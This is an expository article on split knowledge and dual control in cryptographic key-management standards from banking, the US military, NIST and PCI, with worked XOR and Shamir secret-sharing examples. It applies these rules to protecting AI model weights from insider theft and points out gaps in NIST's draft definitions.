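# Split Knowledge and Dual Control in Key Management Standards, and Their Use for Protecting AI Model Weights

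## Why a key should not depend on one person

Split knowledge and dual control are two rules for handling cryptographic keys. Under split knowledge, a key exists outside protected hardware only as parts held by different people, and too few parts reveal nothing about the key. Under dual control, every operation requires at least two authorised people. Armed forces and banks have written such rules since at least the 1980s, because one key can protect a great deal of money or information and one person may be dishonest or easily fooled. An AI developer's model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, are comparably valuable because anyone who copies them can run the model. A developer that encrypts its weights must protect the key and decide how many people should be needed to use it.

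### Keys that protect data and keys that protect keys

An encryption algorithm is a public procedure that takes two inputs, the data and a secret number called the key. *Recommendation for Key Management* (Barker, 2020), the US government's general guidance on the subject, defines a key as a value that lets those who know it, and no one else, reproduce, reverse or verify a cryptographic operation.

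Security does not depend on keeping the algorithm secret. The foreword to ANSI's *Financial Institution Key Management (Wholesale)* (1985), a banking standard usually known as X9.17, compares encryption to a vault whose lock design is public and whose security comes from keeping the combination secret. The algorithm banks used at the time took a key with 56 independent bits. Modern keys commonly have 128 or 256, which gives far too many possibilities for an attacker to try them all. But an attacker who has obtained the key can decrypt with the same published algorithm as the owner, and just as fast. In Barker's comparison, even the strongest safe gives no security against a burglar who knows the combination.

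A stolen key is also worse than most stolen secrets because the thief can read everything encrypted under it, rather than a single document. That often includes messages that an eavesdropper recorded earlier and could not read at the time. In 1985 the Commission to Review DOD Security Policy and Practices gave this reason in *Keeping the Nation's Secrets* for wanting special controls on cryptographic material, whose loss could expose any classified information passing over the channels it protected. The owner may not notice the theft, since a copied key stays where it was.

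Organisations limit the number of keys that need the heaviest protection by encrypting keys with other keys. To protect a file of model weights, a program generates a data-encryption key and encrypts the file with it. A second key, the key-encryption key, then encrypts the first, a step called wrapping. The wrapped key can be stored on the same disk as the encrypted file because it is useless to anyone who lacks the key-encryption key. To read the weights again, the program must first have the data-encryption key unwrapped. The secrecy of a very large file therefore depends on protecting a key-encryption key of a few dozen bytes.

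The key-encryption key usually lives in a hardware security module (HSM), a tamper-resistant device that stores keys and uses them without revealing them. An HSM is one kind of cryptographic module, the standards' general term for hardware, software or firmware that performs cryptography inside a defined boundary. The program sends the wrapped key to the HSM, which unwraps it. As early as 1985, ANSI prohibited any equipment that could reveal a plaintext (unencrypted) key, even if it malfunctioned, except for facilities whose purpose was to generate keys.

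Even with wrapping, people still have to handle some keys. ANSI laid out keys in two or three layers. In the two-layer version, a key-encryption key protects data keys; the three-layer version adds another key-encryption key on top. Keys in the lower layers travel over the network in wrapped form, but no higher key exists to wrap the top key, and the standard prohibited sending it electronically, so somebody had to carry it. In a modern installation, people still handle keys at a few moments, such as when staff load a master key into a new HSM or restore one from backup. Organisations formally assign people, called key custodians, to hold the parts of a key at these moments, and the rules on split knowledge and dual control are mostly about them.

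### Knowing a key and using a key

Split knowledge limits what one person can learn about a key, and dual control limits what one person can do with it. An organisation can achieve one without the other. PCI DSS, the payment card industry's general data security standard, includes both aims. According to the text reproduced by Securitm, a Russian compliance service, it must be impossible for anyone to know a secret key in the clear, or for a single person to carry out an operation that involves such a key.

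The U.S. military has used dual control without split knowledge. The Air Force's *Communications Security (COMSEC) User Requirements* (1997) required "two-person integrity" for Top Secret keying material, which then included printed lists and punched tape. Units had to store the material behind two different combination locks, make sure no one person could open both, and name in writing everyone who knew each combination. Opening the safe therefore took two people, but once it was open, either of them could read the key list and memorise a line.

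At that point, the other officer's attention protects the key. The Air Force therefore required two people who knew the procedures and could recognise a breach of them, and the official US definition in NIST's glossary entry *two-person control* has the same condition. The Air Force also had a weaker arrangement, the no-lone zone, in which two authorised people had to be present in the area but did not both have to handle the material. For emergencies, units kept a central record of all the combinations, each in its own package, inside a container approved for Top Secret storage. Unless that container also took two people to open, anyone with access to it could have opened both locks alone.

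Conversely, a company can have split knowledge without dual control. For example, it might give each of two custodians one part of a key, prepared so that neither part reveals anything about the whole, but use an HSM that accepts the parts from anyone at the console. One custodian goes on holiday and leaves her part with the other, who enters both and loads the key alone. The company had split knowledge when it issued the parts, but it never had dual control. If the borrowed part was written on paper, split knowledge has now failed too, because one person has seen both parts. If it was on a smart card that he could insert but not read, he still does not know the key, but he has used it without anyone else's agreement.

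In the PCI DSS guidance, as the reference site WithPCI reproduces it, the definition of dual control closes this gap by barring anyone from accessing or using another person's password, PIN or key. ANSI's definition had instead required split knowledge wherever people generated, carried, loaded, stored or retrieved keys by hand. That makes sense for a key on paper, because a watching colleague cannot stop the person handling it from reading it. Split knowledge matters less for an operation such as changing an HSM's settings, where no key is visible and the only concern is who may authorize the change.

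### What a second person protects against

The most obvious threat is an insider with authorized access, whom outer walls and guards do little to stop. According to FBI Studies (2015), one such insider, John Walker of the US Navy, walked into the Soviet embassy in Washington in 1967 and handed over a sample of the key lists for the KL-47, a Top Secret cipher machine. He was still selling Navy secrets to the KGB years after he retired in 1976.

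Vetting helps, but it is slow and judges people at one point in time. The Commission that reported on US military security in November 1985, after a series of Navy espionage arrests, thought the more likely danger was someone recruited after receiving a clearance. The Defense Department was supposed to reinvestigate holders of the highest clearances every five years. About 700,000 people held such clearances and investigators were getting through roughly 27,000 a year, so one full round would have taken about 26 years. The Commission recommended a general policy that nobody work alone where Top Secret material was used or stored. Such a rule does not depend on knowing which employee is dishonest.

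Requiring two people also helps when the employee is honest. Someone who threatens a custodian's family, or sends a convincing forged order from the chief executive, cannot gain use of the key through that custodian alone. They must also coerce or deceive a second person, who may raise the alarm. This makes custodians somewhat safer, because they can truthfully say that they are unable to comply alone. Similarly, a thief with one administrator's card and PIN can give only one of the two required approvals. That protection is lost if both cards are kept in the same drawer, or if both administrators approve requests from the same compromised computer.

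Suppose, for illustration, that each of ten custodians has a 1 per cent chance of turning malicious in a given year, independently of the others. If any one custodian can use the key alone, the chance that at least one malicious custodian can do so is about 9.6 per cent. If using the key takes two people, at least two custodians must be malicious, and the chance of that is about 0.4 per cent. Most of this improvement depends on the assumption of independence. Custodians who are close friends or who answer to the same manager are not independent, so the true figure for them would be higher.

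These controls do not prevent collusion. If enough custodians agree to misuse a key, they can, because the system is designed to accept their combined authority, and neither a lock nor an HSM can distinguish a conspiracy from legitimate use. An insider could plausibly recruit another, as Walker did. By the end, he was selling material that his son Michael had stolen while serving on the aircraft carrier *Nimitz*. Father and son were not joint custodians of anything, so the case does not test a two-person rule. An organisation can make a conspiracy harder to assemble, though not impossible, by requiring more people or by choosing custodians who have little to do with each other.

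### From safes to bank keys

Two-person rules for secret material were in force before the Walker affair, although people did not always follow them. In June 1985, *US assesses and reacts to Soviet spy damage* in The Christian Science Monitor reported that the Navy would now strictly enforce an existing rule that two people be present when secret documents were destroyed. By 1997 the Air Force was applying two-person integrity to Top Secret keys at every stage, from storage and issue to transport and destruction. It exempted units under field conditions and material still sealed in the National Security Agency's protective packaging. The U.S. Army's 2020 communications security manual, *ATP 6-02.75*, still has a section on two-person integrity.

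The banks wrote their version at about the same time, but not in response to the spy scandal. ANSI approved X9.17 on 4 April 1985, almost twelve weeks before the Secretary of Defense set up the Commission. The working group had members from large banks and IBM, and two from the National Security Agency. Military habits may have reached the banks that way, though a membership list cannot show who proposed what. The group mainly wanted to automate, because it considered moving keys by hand "time consuming, expensive and insecure". It required two people for the steps that machines could not take over: generating keys for manual distribution, entering plaintext keys into equipment, getting into the place where keys were stored, and moving keys in or out.

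These clauses then spread to the US government and the payment industry. NIST's *Key Management Using ANSI X9.17* (1992) brought the voluntary banking standard into the government's series of computer security standards. NIST, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, had two members in the working group when it was still called the National Bureau of Standards. One was Elaine Barker, who thirty-five years later wrote the federal guidance on keys quoted above. For the payment industry, the X9 committee issued further standards, including X9.24, which requires strict dual control and split knowledge for full-length keys, according to the summary by GlobalSpec, a catalogue of standards. The PCI Security Standards Council (2018) merged another X9 document, on PIN security, into its own rules.

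### Who issues the rules now, and whom they bind

Three families of rules matter today, and they differ in whom they bind.

NIST's key management guidance, Special Publication 800-57, applies to US federal agencies that use cryptography to protect sensitive but unclassified information. It doesn't cover systems that handle national security information unless the responsible officials decide otherwise. Everyone else may follow it voluntarily, so a private AI company has to follow it only if a contract or law requires it. Barker's edition dates from May 2020. A draft successor, Barker and Barker's *Recommendation for Key Management* (2025), has the same scope and was open for public comment until 5 February 2026.

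FIPS 140-3, also a NIST standard, sets security requirements for hardware and software cryptographic modules, including HSMs. Vendors submit their products to accredited laboratories for testing and must fix any that fall short before they can pass. The standard binds federal agencies in their choice of modules, so it also affects vendors that want to sell to them. It does not govern how a customer organises its staff, so a company could buy a validated HSM and give all the administrator cards to one employee.

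The PCI Security Standards Council's *PCI PIN Security Requirements and Testing Procedures* (2021) covers that organisational side for the payment card industry. It applies to organisations that manage, process or transmit customers' PINs from cash machines and shop terminals, and the card brands enforce it. Visa's *Updates to PCI PIN Security Requirements* declared the current version effective immediately on its release in March 2021 and gave directions to the companies that must submit validation documents. The central rule, as reproduced in Securitm's *PCI PIN Security v3.1*, allows the secret keys that protect PINs to exist outside a secure cryptographic device (protected key-handling hardware) only if they are encrypted or if staff store and manage them under dual control and split knowledge.

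The PIN standard also extends the use of FIPS 140-3 beyond the federal government. In Securitm's copy of the standard, one annex requires HSMs to be either approved by the Council or on NIST's list of modules validated at Level 3 or above, on a four-level scale. A payment processor with no federal business may therefore buy hardware that has passed a federal test.

The payment rules are changing. In September 2026 the Council published Key Management Operations 1.0, a separate standard for running key operations. It covers the processes and responsibilities around keys, while other standards cover the strength of the devices. usd's *PCI KMO v1.0* (2026), a note from a German firm that audits companies against PCI standards, explains that the new standard does not replace the PIN standard and that in early October no organisation could yet be certified under it.

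## How a key is divided so that no holder learns it

Suppose an AI company wants to back up the key-encryption key that protects its model weights, in case its HSMs fail, and wants several custodians to hold the backup without any of them learning the key. NIST and the payment industry both reject writing the key down and cutting the paper in half, because each custodian would know half of the key. Their rules are closely aligned on what one part of a key may reveal, but less so on how many parts one person may hold. NIST's new draft also leaves some doubt about whether a holder must be a person.

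### Cutting a key in half

A 128-bit key is a string of 128 ones and zeros, so an attacker who knows nothing about it has 2¹²⁸ possible keys to try, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸. If Alice holds the first 64 bits and Bob holds the last 64, Alice only has to guess Bob's half, which has 2⁶⁴ possibilities, or about 1.8 × 10¹⁹. Knowing half the key saves her far more than half the work. If she can rent hardware that tests a trillion keys per second, she can try them all in about seven months. An outsider with the same hardware would need about 10¹⁹ years.

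Barker writes in the 2020 edition of NIST's guidance that joining two 64-bit shares is not an acceptable way to form a 128-bit key. The general rule is that if it takes k shares to construct a key, any k − 1 of them must give no information about the key except, possibly, its length.

If a 256-bit key is cut into two 128-bit halves, each custodian knows 128 bits of it. This breaks the rule that no custodian may know any part of the key, even though neither could feasibly search the 2¹²⁸ possibilities for the other half today. A rule written this way doesn't depend on estimates of how fast computers will become, or of how secure a particular cipher remains when an attacker knows part of the key.

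### Two methods that reveal nothing

The simplest sound method gives each custodian a value as long as the key. A device usually combines these values with exclusive-or (XOR), which compares two strings bit by bit and writes 0 where they match and 1 where they differ. To divide the four-bit key 1011, the device picks a random string for Alice, say 0110. It then XORs the key with Alice's string and gives the result, 1101, to Bob. XORing Alice's string with Bob's produces the original key, 1011.

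Alice cannot rule out any key by looking at 0110. If the key were 0000, Bob would hold 0110, and if it were 1111, he would hold 1001. Each of the sixteen possible keys matches exactly one string that Bob might hold, and all sixteen are equally likely. With a real 128-bit key, she still has 2¹²⁸ possibilities to consider, as many as someone who holds no part of the key.

Splitting a key into components that are combined by XOR works only if the components are random. Suppose Alice and Bob must each generate a component, and Bob types in a string of zeros. XORing a value with zeros leaves it unchanged, so Alice's component is the key. Partly for this reason, Barker requires a validated cryptographic module to generate every key and share, unless they come from another source that the US government has approved for protecting national security information.

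XOR works for any number of components, but the device needs all of them to rebuild the key. With five components, any four reveal nothing about the key. If a fire destroys one, the other four are useless, and nothing encrypted under the key can be decrypted unless there is another copy of the lost component or the key.

Organisations that want to survive such a loss use a secret-sharing scheme, most often the one cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979. Its simplest version works because it takes two points to determine a straight line. The arithmetic is modular, which means keeping only the remainder after dividing each result by a fixed number. If that number is 11, every value lies between 0 and 10.

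Say the secret is 7. The device picks a random slope, here 3, and uses the line f(x) = 7 + 3x modulo 11. The secret is the value at x = 0, and the three custodians receive the values at x = 1, 2 and 3:

- f(1) = 10
- f(2) = 13, which is 2 modulo 11
- f(3) = 16, which is 5 modulo 11

Any two custodians can now recover the secret. The first and second subtract their shares to get 2 − 10 = −8, which is 3 modulo 11, so the slope is 3. Subtracting the slope from the first share gives the secret, 10 − 3 = 7. The second and third find the same slope, 5 − 2 = 3, and subtract it twice from the second share to get 2 − 6 = −4, which is 7 modulo 11. The first and third shares are two steps apart and differ by 5 − 10 = −5, which is 6 modulo 11. The slope is half of that, 3, and the secret is again 10 − 3 = 7.

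The first custodian knows only that the line passes through 10 at x = 1. A secret of 0 would require a slope of 10, a secret of 1 would require a slope of 9, and so on up to a secret of 10, which would require a slope of 0. Because each secret matches exactly one slope and the device chose among all eleven slopes with equal probability, all eleven secrets remain equally likely.

A small mistake in the method can reveal something about the secret. In ordinary arithmetic, the second share would be 13, which is the secret plus twice the slope, so its holder could conclude that the secret is odd. Modulo 11, the holder cannot conclude this, because doubling the slopes 0 to 10 produces every value from 0 to 10 once. A programmer might also forbid a slope of 0 because it makes every share equal to the secret, but then the first custodian, whose share is 10, could rule out 10 as the secret. For a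 128-bit key, excluding one value in 2¹²⁸ would make no practical difference, but revealing whether the key is odd or even would halve the number of keys to search.

Real systems use much larger numbers, or apply the scheme to each byte of the key separately. To require m shares instead of two, they replace the line with a curve that has m − 1 random coefficients. The table compares the methods for a 128-bit key.

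| Method | Possibilities left to one holder | Parts needed | If one part is lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two 64-bit halves | 2⁶⁴ | Both | Key lost, unless the owner can search 2⁶⁴ values |
| XOR of two 128-bit components | 2¹²⁸ | Both | Key lost |
| 2-of-3 secret sharing | 2¹²⁸ | Any two | The other two recover the key |

### When NIST requires a split

NIST does not generally require anyone to divide a key. When a secret key is carried by hand, Barker allows it to be encrypted, divided into shares under split-knowledge procedures, or given suitable physical protection, such as a trusted courier. A federal agency can therefore hand a whole plaintext key to one courier it trusts and still comply. The central rule of the payment industry's PIN standard would not allow this.

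For keys in storage, the 2020 edition accepts encryption, a validated module, or secure storage such as a safe, but does not list splitting. Barker also tells organisations not to distribute a key that only protects stored data, except for backup or to other authorized parties who may need the data. For a company that encrypts its weights on disk, split knowledge under NIST's guidance would mostly apply to backup copies of the key and to loading keys into new HSMs.

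An organisation that chooses split knowledge must follow stricter rules, under which the key may exist outside a validated module only as shares. The module can create the whole key and split it on export, or the shares can be generated first, so that the key does not exist until a module combines them. With XOR, two custodians can generate their components on separate devices. A threshold scheme is less flexible. In the 2-of-3 example, two shares can be independent random numbers, but some device must compute the third from them, and that device could also compute the secret.

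Each share must also be at least as strong as the data's protection requires, so a 64-bit half of a 128-bit key is too weak. Staff who distribute the shares by hand must send each one separately to its intended recipient, either wrapped or under physical protection. FIPS 140-3 covers how the receiving module should accept the shares.

### What the 2025 draft changes

These 2020 rules are still current. Comments on the draft of Revision 6 (Barker and Barker, 2025) have closed, but NIST's *Key Management* page, which includes a document released in April 2026, still lists the revision as a draft. Encryption Consulting, a firm that sells key-management services, advises readers to follow Revision 5 until the new edition is final.

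The draft keeps the operative clauses almost word for word but replaces the definition of split knowledge. The 2020 edition defines it as a process that divides a key into n shares, each of which gives no knowledge of the key on its own. The draft instead defines a "split-knowledge procedure", which establishes a key by using an approved method to combine several shares, each known to a single entity. The announcement's short summary omits this change, and the change log records it only as a new glossary term.

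The older definition, in Barker's wording, let holders either combine their shares to recreate the key or each use a share in a separate cryptographic operation on the data. The new definition seems to leave out the second option, in which the key need never exist in one place. For example, decrypting a message in RSA, a widely used public-key system, means raising a number to a secret power. If that power were 5, one server could raise the number to the power 2 and another to the power 3, and multiplying their results would give the fifth power without either server ever holding the 5.

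An organisation with such a system meets the 2020 definition as long as each share reveals nothing about the key, but it does not clearly meet the draft's, because nobody establishes a key by combining shares. The draft does not prohibit the technique, but a regulator who copied its definition into a rule for model weights might exclude an arrangement safer than the one the rule describes. It is safer because the shares never come together, so an attacker cannot steal a reassembled key by breaking into the combining device at the right moment.

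The draft's glossary entry for "key share" also appears to contain a mathematical error. It allows any k of the n shares to construct the key, but seems to print the condition as k ≥ n instead of k ≤ n. Taken literally, k ≥ n would require at least as many shares as exist, which rules out 2-of-3 and every other scheme that tolerates the loss of a share.

The 2020 edition has the same slip in the same entry, but its separate definition of split knowledge correctly gives the condition in words, that k is less than or equal to n. Barker and Barker removed that definition, so their glossary no longer contains the correct version. Few engineers would be misled, since the entry with the slip also describes what k − 1 or fewer shares reveal. An auditor with a checklist, or a lawyer drafting a contract that incorporates the glossary, might take the inequality sign more literally.

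In 2020, Barker wrote that a share must provide no knowledge of the key and gave appearing randomly generated as an example, introduced by "e.g." The draft also changes this to "i.e.", which makes appearing random the explanation of what "no knowledge" means. But a share can look random and still reveal part of the key. Each half of a random 128-bit key does so, revealing 64 bits. The rule about k − 1 shares still excludes this split, so it is the sentence to copy.

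### Whether a holder must be a person

The new definition requires that each share be known to only a single entity, which Barker and Barker define as a person, an organisation, a device or a process. Three servers could therefore each hold one share of a key. An administrator with full access to all three could then read the shares and compute the key, even though no single server holds the key.

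The clause on carrying keys by hand would prevent this, because it requires people to handle the shares so that "no single individual can acquire access to all key shares". The draft also permits automated distribution of shares over a network, the setting where machines are most likely to hold them. The clause for that case requires only encryption of sufficient strength and does not mention individuals, so it lacks the protection against a single insider.

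A company may have good reasons to let machines hold the parts of a key. A service that restarts overnight can't wait for two custodians to arrive with smart cards, and an intruder who breaks into one server still lacks the key. However, this arrangement doesn't stop a dishonest administrator.

In NIST's guidance, Barker expects a human "sponsor" to be responsible for managing any key that a device or process owns. Neither edition requires the devices that hold shares of one key to have different sponsors. A rule for model weights could close the gap by adding that requirement, and could also bar any one person from having administrative access to enough of the devices to rebuild the key. Without these additions, the rule should say "person" where the draft says "entity".

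The clause about individuals also has a weakness in both editions. It bars one person from getting access to *all* the shares, which is enough for XOR components, because a person who lacks even one of them learns nothing, but too weak for a threshold scheme. In the 2-of-3 example, someone with only the first two shares can calculate the secret by hand. The general rule on k − 1 shares does not prevent this, since it limits what the shares reveal and not how many of them a person may collect. The clause should prohibit access to enough shares to reconstruct the key, as the payment industry's rule does.

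### How the payment rules make the parts

Payment rules distinguish key components from key shares, while NIST's draft mostly uses one term and NIST's glossary treats "cryptographic key component" as another name for a key share. Under the payment rules, a key component is one of two or more full-length values that must all be combined to form the key, as with XOR. A key share belongs to an m-of-n scheme, in which any m of the n shares are enough. Losing one component therefore destroys the key, but losing one share may be harmless if at least m remain.

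Under PCI DSS requirement 3.7.6, staff who carry out key-management operations by hand on a cleartext key must use split knowledge and dual control. A note to the requirement rules out merely splitting a key into two parts. An organisation can instead generate components or shares with an approved random number generator inside a secure cryptographic device, or follow ISO 19592, the international standard on secret sharing, or an equivalent industry standard.

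In NIST's clauses on splitting, Barker states the property that shares must have and gives concatenation as a method that lacks it, but does not name a scheme that has it. An engineer who invents a scheme could wrongly believe that it has this property, as the programmer who excluded a slope of zero did. The reference to ISO 19592 removes most of that risk by pointing to a published method. Similarly, the PIN standard requires any m-of-n arrangement to use a recognised secret-sharing scheme such as Shamir's.

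### How many parts one custodian may hold

The PCI Security Standards Council's PIN standard limits how much of a key one person can collect, both in transit (requirement 8-2) and in custody (requirement 21-2). Under requirement 8-2, in the copy that Securitm publishes, a person with access to one component or share must not have access to others "sufficient to form the necessary threshold to derive the key".

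If any m shares can derive the key, nobody may have access to more than m − 1 of them. In the standard's own example, any three shares can derive the key, so nobody may have access to more than two. The standard's wording is a little loose, and could be taken to limit only the other shares a person can obtain. Someone who already has one share could then obtain two more and derive the key, but the example excludes that reading.

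Assessors test requirement 8-2 in three ways. They examine the written procedures, they observe transfers and interview staff, and they check records of past transfers to confirm that the method never gave anyone enough shares to form the key. In the first two tests, they also check whether a person could have obtained further shares "without detection". An organisation can therefore satisfy an assessor with packaging or storage that would reveal an intrusion, even if it would not physically prevent one. That seems reasonable for a key, because an organisation that discovers an opened envelope in time can replace the key before anyone has used it. It is less reassuring when the thief may already have a copy of the encrypted file, because replacing the key does not protect that copy.

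The custody rule, which appears in Securitm's copy as 21-2.4, requires procedures to ensure that no custodian ever has access to enough components or shares to reconstruct a key. In one of its examples, a 3-of-5 scheme, a single custodian may have access to shares A and B, and a second custodian with share C must take part to rebuild the key. According to the standard, this maintains dual control.

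The m in an m-of-n scheme counts shares, so a "3-of-5" scheme does not necessarily require three people to agree. The number of people needed depends on who holds the shares. The payment rule guarantees only that at least two people are needed, however large m is. An 8-of-10 scheme would comply even if one custodian held seven shares and three others held one each. The first custodian could then rebuild the key with the help of any one of the others.

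An organisation that wants to require more people to rebuild the key must limit how many shares each person may hold. If rebuilding takes m shares and nobody holds more than s, at least m divided by s people, rounded up, must take part. With m = 5 and a limit of two shares each, that is at least three people. The simplest rule is one share per person, so that rebuilding the key always takes m people. This rule also makes it easier to work out the effect of losing custodians. In a 3-of-5 scheme with one share each, the organisation can lose any two custodians and still recover the key. If two custodians hold two shares each and a third holds the last one, losing the first two leaves one share, and the key cannot be recovered.

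Letting one person hold more than one share has some advantages. A small firm may not have five people it trusts with a key, and giving a senior custodian two shares makes it easier to gather enough shares at short notice. Two people may be enough for payment keys, where the aim is to prevent anyone from acting alone. A rule for frontier model weights might require more than two, and it would then have to specify a minimum number of people, not just of shares.

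### What former custodians remember

In the example of a 2-of-3 scheme that Securitm reproduces, a custodian must not have current or prior knowledge of more than one share. Prior knowledge counts because a custodian who has handed over a share may remember it or have kept a copy. Someone who once held share A therefore cannot receive share B or C, since with two shares that person could recreate the key.

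Under this rule, an organisation gradually runs out of eligible custodians. In a 2-of-3 scheme, anyone who has held a share can only hold that same share again for as long as the key is in use. A 3-of-5 scheme is less restrictive, since someone who has held share A may later hold B, but not C after that. To apply the rule, the organisation must keep a record of every past assignment. Assessors examine access controls and access logs to check that custodians cannot collect enough shares to reconstruct the key.

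Barring reassignment does not solve the whole problem, because two people may know share A after it passes from one custodian to another. A former custodian who left on bad terms could collude with any current holder of B or C. Each handover increases the number of people who could conspire, though it still takes two of them. NIST's draft appears stricter here, perhaps unintentionally, because Barker and Barker's definition has each share known to only a single entity, which would exclude a share that two people have read.

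One remedy is to issue new shares of the same key. In the toy example, the device keeps the secret at 7 and picks a new random slope, say 5, which gives new shares of 1, 6 and 0. Old shares do not combine correctly with new ones, so a former custodian who remembers the old first share, 10, and obtains the new second share, 6, will calculate a slope of 7 and the wrong secret, 3. The organisation must still destroy the old shares, because any two of them reveal the key. If two former custodians each remember an old share, issuing new ones does not help, and the organisation has to replace the key and re-encrypt whatever it protects.

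The PCI Security Standards Council may eventually move the payment rules for these cases from its PIN standard into its new standard for key management operations. A roadmap in the Council's *From Vision to Value* suggests this by placing "PCI PIN Integration" next to the new standard. For now, as usd points out, the new standard does not replace the PIN standard, so requirements 8-2 and 21-2 of the PIN standard's 2021 edition are still the clauses to compare with NIST's.

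## How standards require two people for one operation

Splitting a key stops one person from learning it, but an organisation must also decide who may load the key, use it, change the settings of the device that holds it or delete the device's logs. Standards use several terms for involving a second person: dual control, multiparty control, dual authorization, separation of duties and two-person integrity. These terms differ in whether two people must act together and in what each may learn. The payment industry requires dual control for keys that protect PINs, while NIST mostly lets organisations choose.

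### Dual control in the payment rules

The fullest definition of dual control is in the glossary of the PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry (PCI) PIN Security Requirements and Testing Procedures* (2021). It defines dual control as a process in which two or more separate entities, usually people, act together to protect sensitive functions or information. These entities are equally responsible for physically protecting the materials involved, and it must be impossible for any one person to access or use the materials alone.

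The word "entities" might seem to allow two servers run by one administrator, but the condition about a single person rules this out.

When people handle a key by hand, dual control also requires split knowledge, as in ANSI's 1985 standard. Two custodians who carry a printout of the whole key in one envelope therefore break the rule, even if they stay together the whole time.

The Council's online glossary defines *dual control* slightly differently, to mean that no single person is "permitted" to access or use the key, whereas the PIN standard requires that no single person be *able* to. Suppose two administrators each have full rights over an HSM, and company policy tells them to work together. That policy arguably satisfies the online glossary, but either administrator could still use the key alone. To meet the PIN standard's wording, the company needs a control that prevents this, such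 as two locks or a device that requires a second login.

PCI DSS, in the copy that Securitm publishes, defines dual control more briefly, as requiring two or more people to authenticate the use of a key or perform a key-management function. It defines split knowledge separately, so it is easier to tell which of the two an organisation lacks.

"Must" and "shall" mark mandatory requirements in the PIN standard and "should" marks best practice, although national or local law prevails where it conflicts.

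### What NIST's key guidance has instead

Barker's 2020 guidance for federal agencies has no glossary entry for dual control. Its access control rule applies to one requester at a time. Before performing a key-management function, the system must verify the requester's identity and authorization. If an organisation owns a key, several people may be authorized to use it, but the rule does not require them to act together.

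Barker puts more weight on traceability. Organisations must be able to identify the person, device or process responsible for any access to a plaintext key, and should be able to do the same for encrypted keys and key shares. People who know that the system records their access are less likely to misuse a key, and the records help investigators work out when a compromise happened and who could have been involved. But a log doesn't stop an employee who no longer cares about being caught, and it can't retrieve a copied file.

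The 2025 draft adds very little. Barker and Barker offer dual-control procedures as one option for protecting printed keys. An agency can choose another option and still comply, and a company that never prints its keys would have no reason to consult the clause.

### Multiparty control and key splitting

NIST has more to offer on the subject in its guidance for people who design key management systems. Barker, Smid and colleagues (2013), in *A Framework for Designing Cryptographic Key Management Systems*, also known as SP 800-130, use the term multiparty control. A function under multiparty control runs only after k of n entities have authenticated themselves and the system has confirmed that they are authorized. (NIST's k is the m of an m-of-n rule.)

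In the ordinary case Barker and colleagues describe, a caller sends the system an identity, a password or other proof of that identity, the name of a function and the identifier of a key. The access control system checks the proof and looks for the caller on a list stored with the key. It refuses the request or has the cryptographic module carry it out. For multiparty control, the system would hold the request until k different callers had passed these checks.

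Barker and colleagues treat key splitting as one technique for multiparty control, since at least k people must agree to form the key. They note that organisations have used it for root or master keys.

Counting approvals and splitting a key have different weaknesses. When a system counts approvals, the whole key is already inside the module, so an attacker who can tamper with the count doesn't need a second person. Splitting the key avoids this problem, but once a module has rebuilt the key, the split no longer limits who can use it. For example, if a company requires three of five custodians to load its key-encryption key on Monday but lets any engineer request decryptions for the rest of the week, one person can use the key alone. A company protecting its model weights would probably need to split the backup copy of the key and also require approvals for operations that use the working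 copy.

The framework's mandatory clauses are mostly about documentation. A design must:

- list every function that requires multiparty control, with k and n for each;
- list every key managed by splitting, with its k and n;
- give any known rationale for why k participants are enough and k − 1 are not;
- state whether the entities that the system recognises are people, devices or organisations.

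Barker and colleagues recommend multiparty control but do not require it. They write that it "should be used for highly sensitive functions", for example by requiring two or more individuals to be logged on and authenticated. They also advise designers to consider it when a module must output plaintext keys to support older systems. A designer could therefore write that no function requires multiparty control, and the specification would still comply with the framework.

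The requirement to give a rationale is especially useful for approval rules. The designer of a split key can point to the mathematics, but the designer of a 2-of-5 approval rule has to consider every other way of getting two approvals. If one help-desk employee can reset all five approvers' passwords, that employee can log in as two of them and defeat the rule, even though the software counts approvals correctly.

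It also fails if one administrator can add names to the list of approvers or change k from 2 to 1. Barker and colleagues discuss a similar attack, in which someone alters the information stored with a key to add an unauthorized user, who can then decrypt the data. They recommend binding this information cryptographically to the key so the system can detect changes. A rule for model weights could borrow the requirement and make companies explain in writing why no one person can carry out a protected operation, since an assessor would learn more from that explanation than from a ticked box.

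Two years later, *A Profile for U.S. Federal Cryptographic Key Management Systems* (SP 800-152; Barker, Smid and Branstad, 2015) built on the framework to set rules for federal systems themselves, not just for their design documents. The profile separates requirements from recommended additions and optional features, so a contract that demands only compliance with the profile secures only the requirements. A customer that wants two people for a particular function would do better to name the function and set k and n in the contract.

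### Dual authorization

NIST's general catalogue of security controls for federal systems, *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), uses another term. The catalogue is better known as SP 800-53, and its entry AC-3(2) requires an organisation to enforce dual authorization for privileged commands or other actions that the organisation specifies. The number in brackets marks an enhancement, an addition that strengthens a basic control. Four more enhancements apply the same idea to particular actions:

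- AU-9(5) covers moving or deleting audit records.
- CM-5(4) covers changes to system components and system-level information.
- CP-9(7) covers deleting or destroying backups.
- MP-6(7) covers sanitising storage media, which means erasing them so that nobody can recover the data.

The organisation decides which actions, records, components, backups or media each enhancement covers. AC-3(2) is the most useful for an AI company because the company could list decrypting or exporting model weights as actions that require two people. The enhancement for audit records would make it harder for a lone thief to erase the evidence, and the enhancement for system changes could protect the list of approvers.

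The enhancements for backups and sanitisation guard against destruction, which matters for model weights because destroying a key also destroys access to everything encrypted under it. Barker suggests destroying keys deliberately to sanitise large volumes of encrypted key information. An employee who, acting alone, can delete every copy of a key-encryption key can therefore make the company's encrypted weights unusable without touching the files.

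NIST also publishes three baselines, which are starting sets of controls for systems where a breach would have a low, moderate or high impact. None of them includes any of these five enhancements, so even a high-impact system can meet its baseline without any dual authorization. An agency can add the enhancements if its risk assessment shows a need for them.

The discussion of AC-3(2) suggests rotating approvers to reduce the risk of collusion. Rotation works better for approvers than for key custodians, because a system can revoke an approver's rights immediately, but former custodians may remember their shares.

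NIST also asks organisations to consider the risks of dual authorization when public or environmental safety requires an immediate response. An AI company could allow for this by letting one person on night duty cut off access to the weights, but requiring two people to restore access or export a copy.

The standards are less clear about whether the two people must be together. The discussion of AC-3(2) describes a mechanism that needs two authorized individuals to approve an action. NIST's online glossary entry for *dual authorization* requires the "presence and actions" of at least two authorized persons, each able to detect incorrect or unauthorized procedures. If an engineer in London submits a command to export weights and a manager in San Francisco approves it by phone, two people have approved the export, but it's doubtful whether the manager was present.

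For a software operation, I would expect the glossary's condition about detecting errors to matter more than physical presence.

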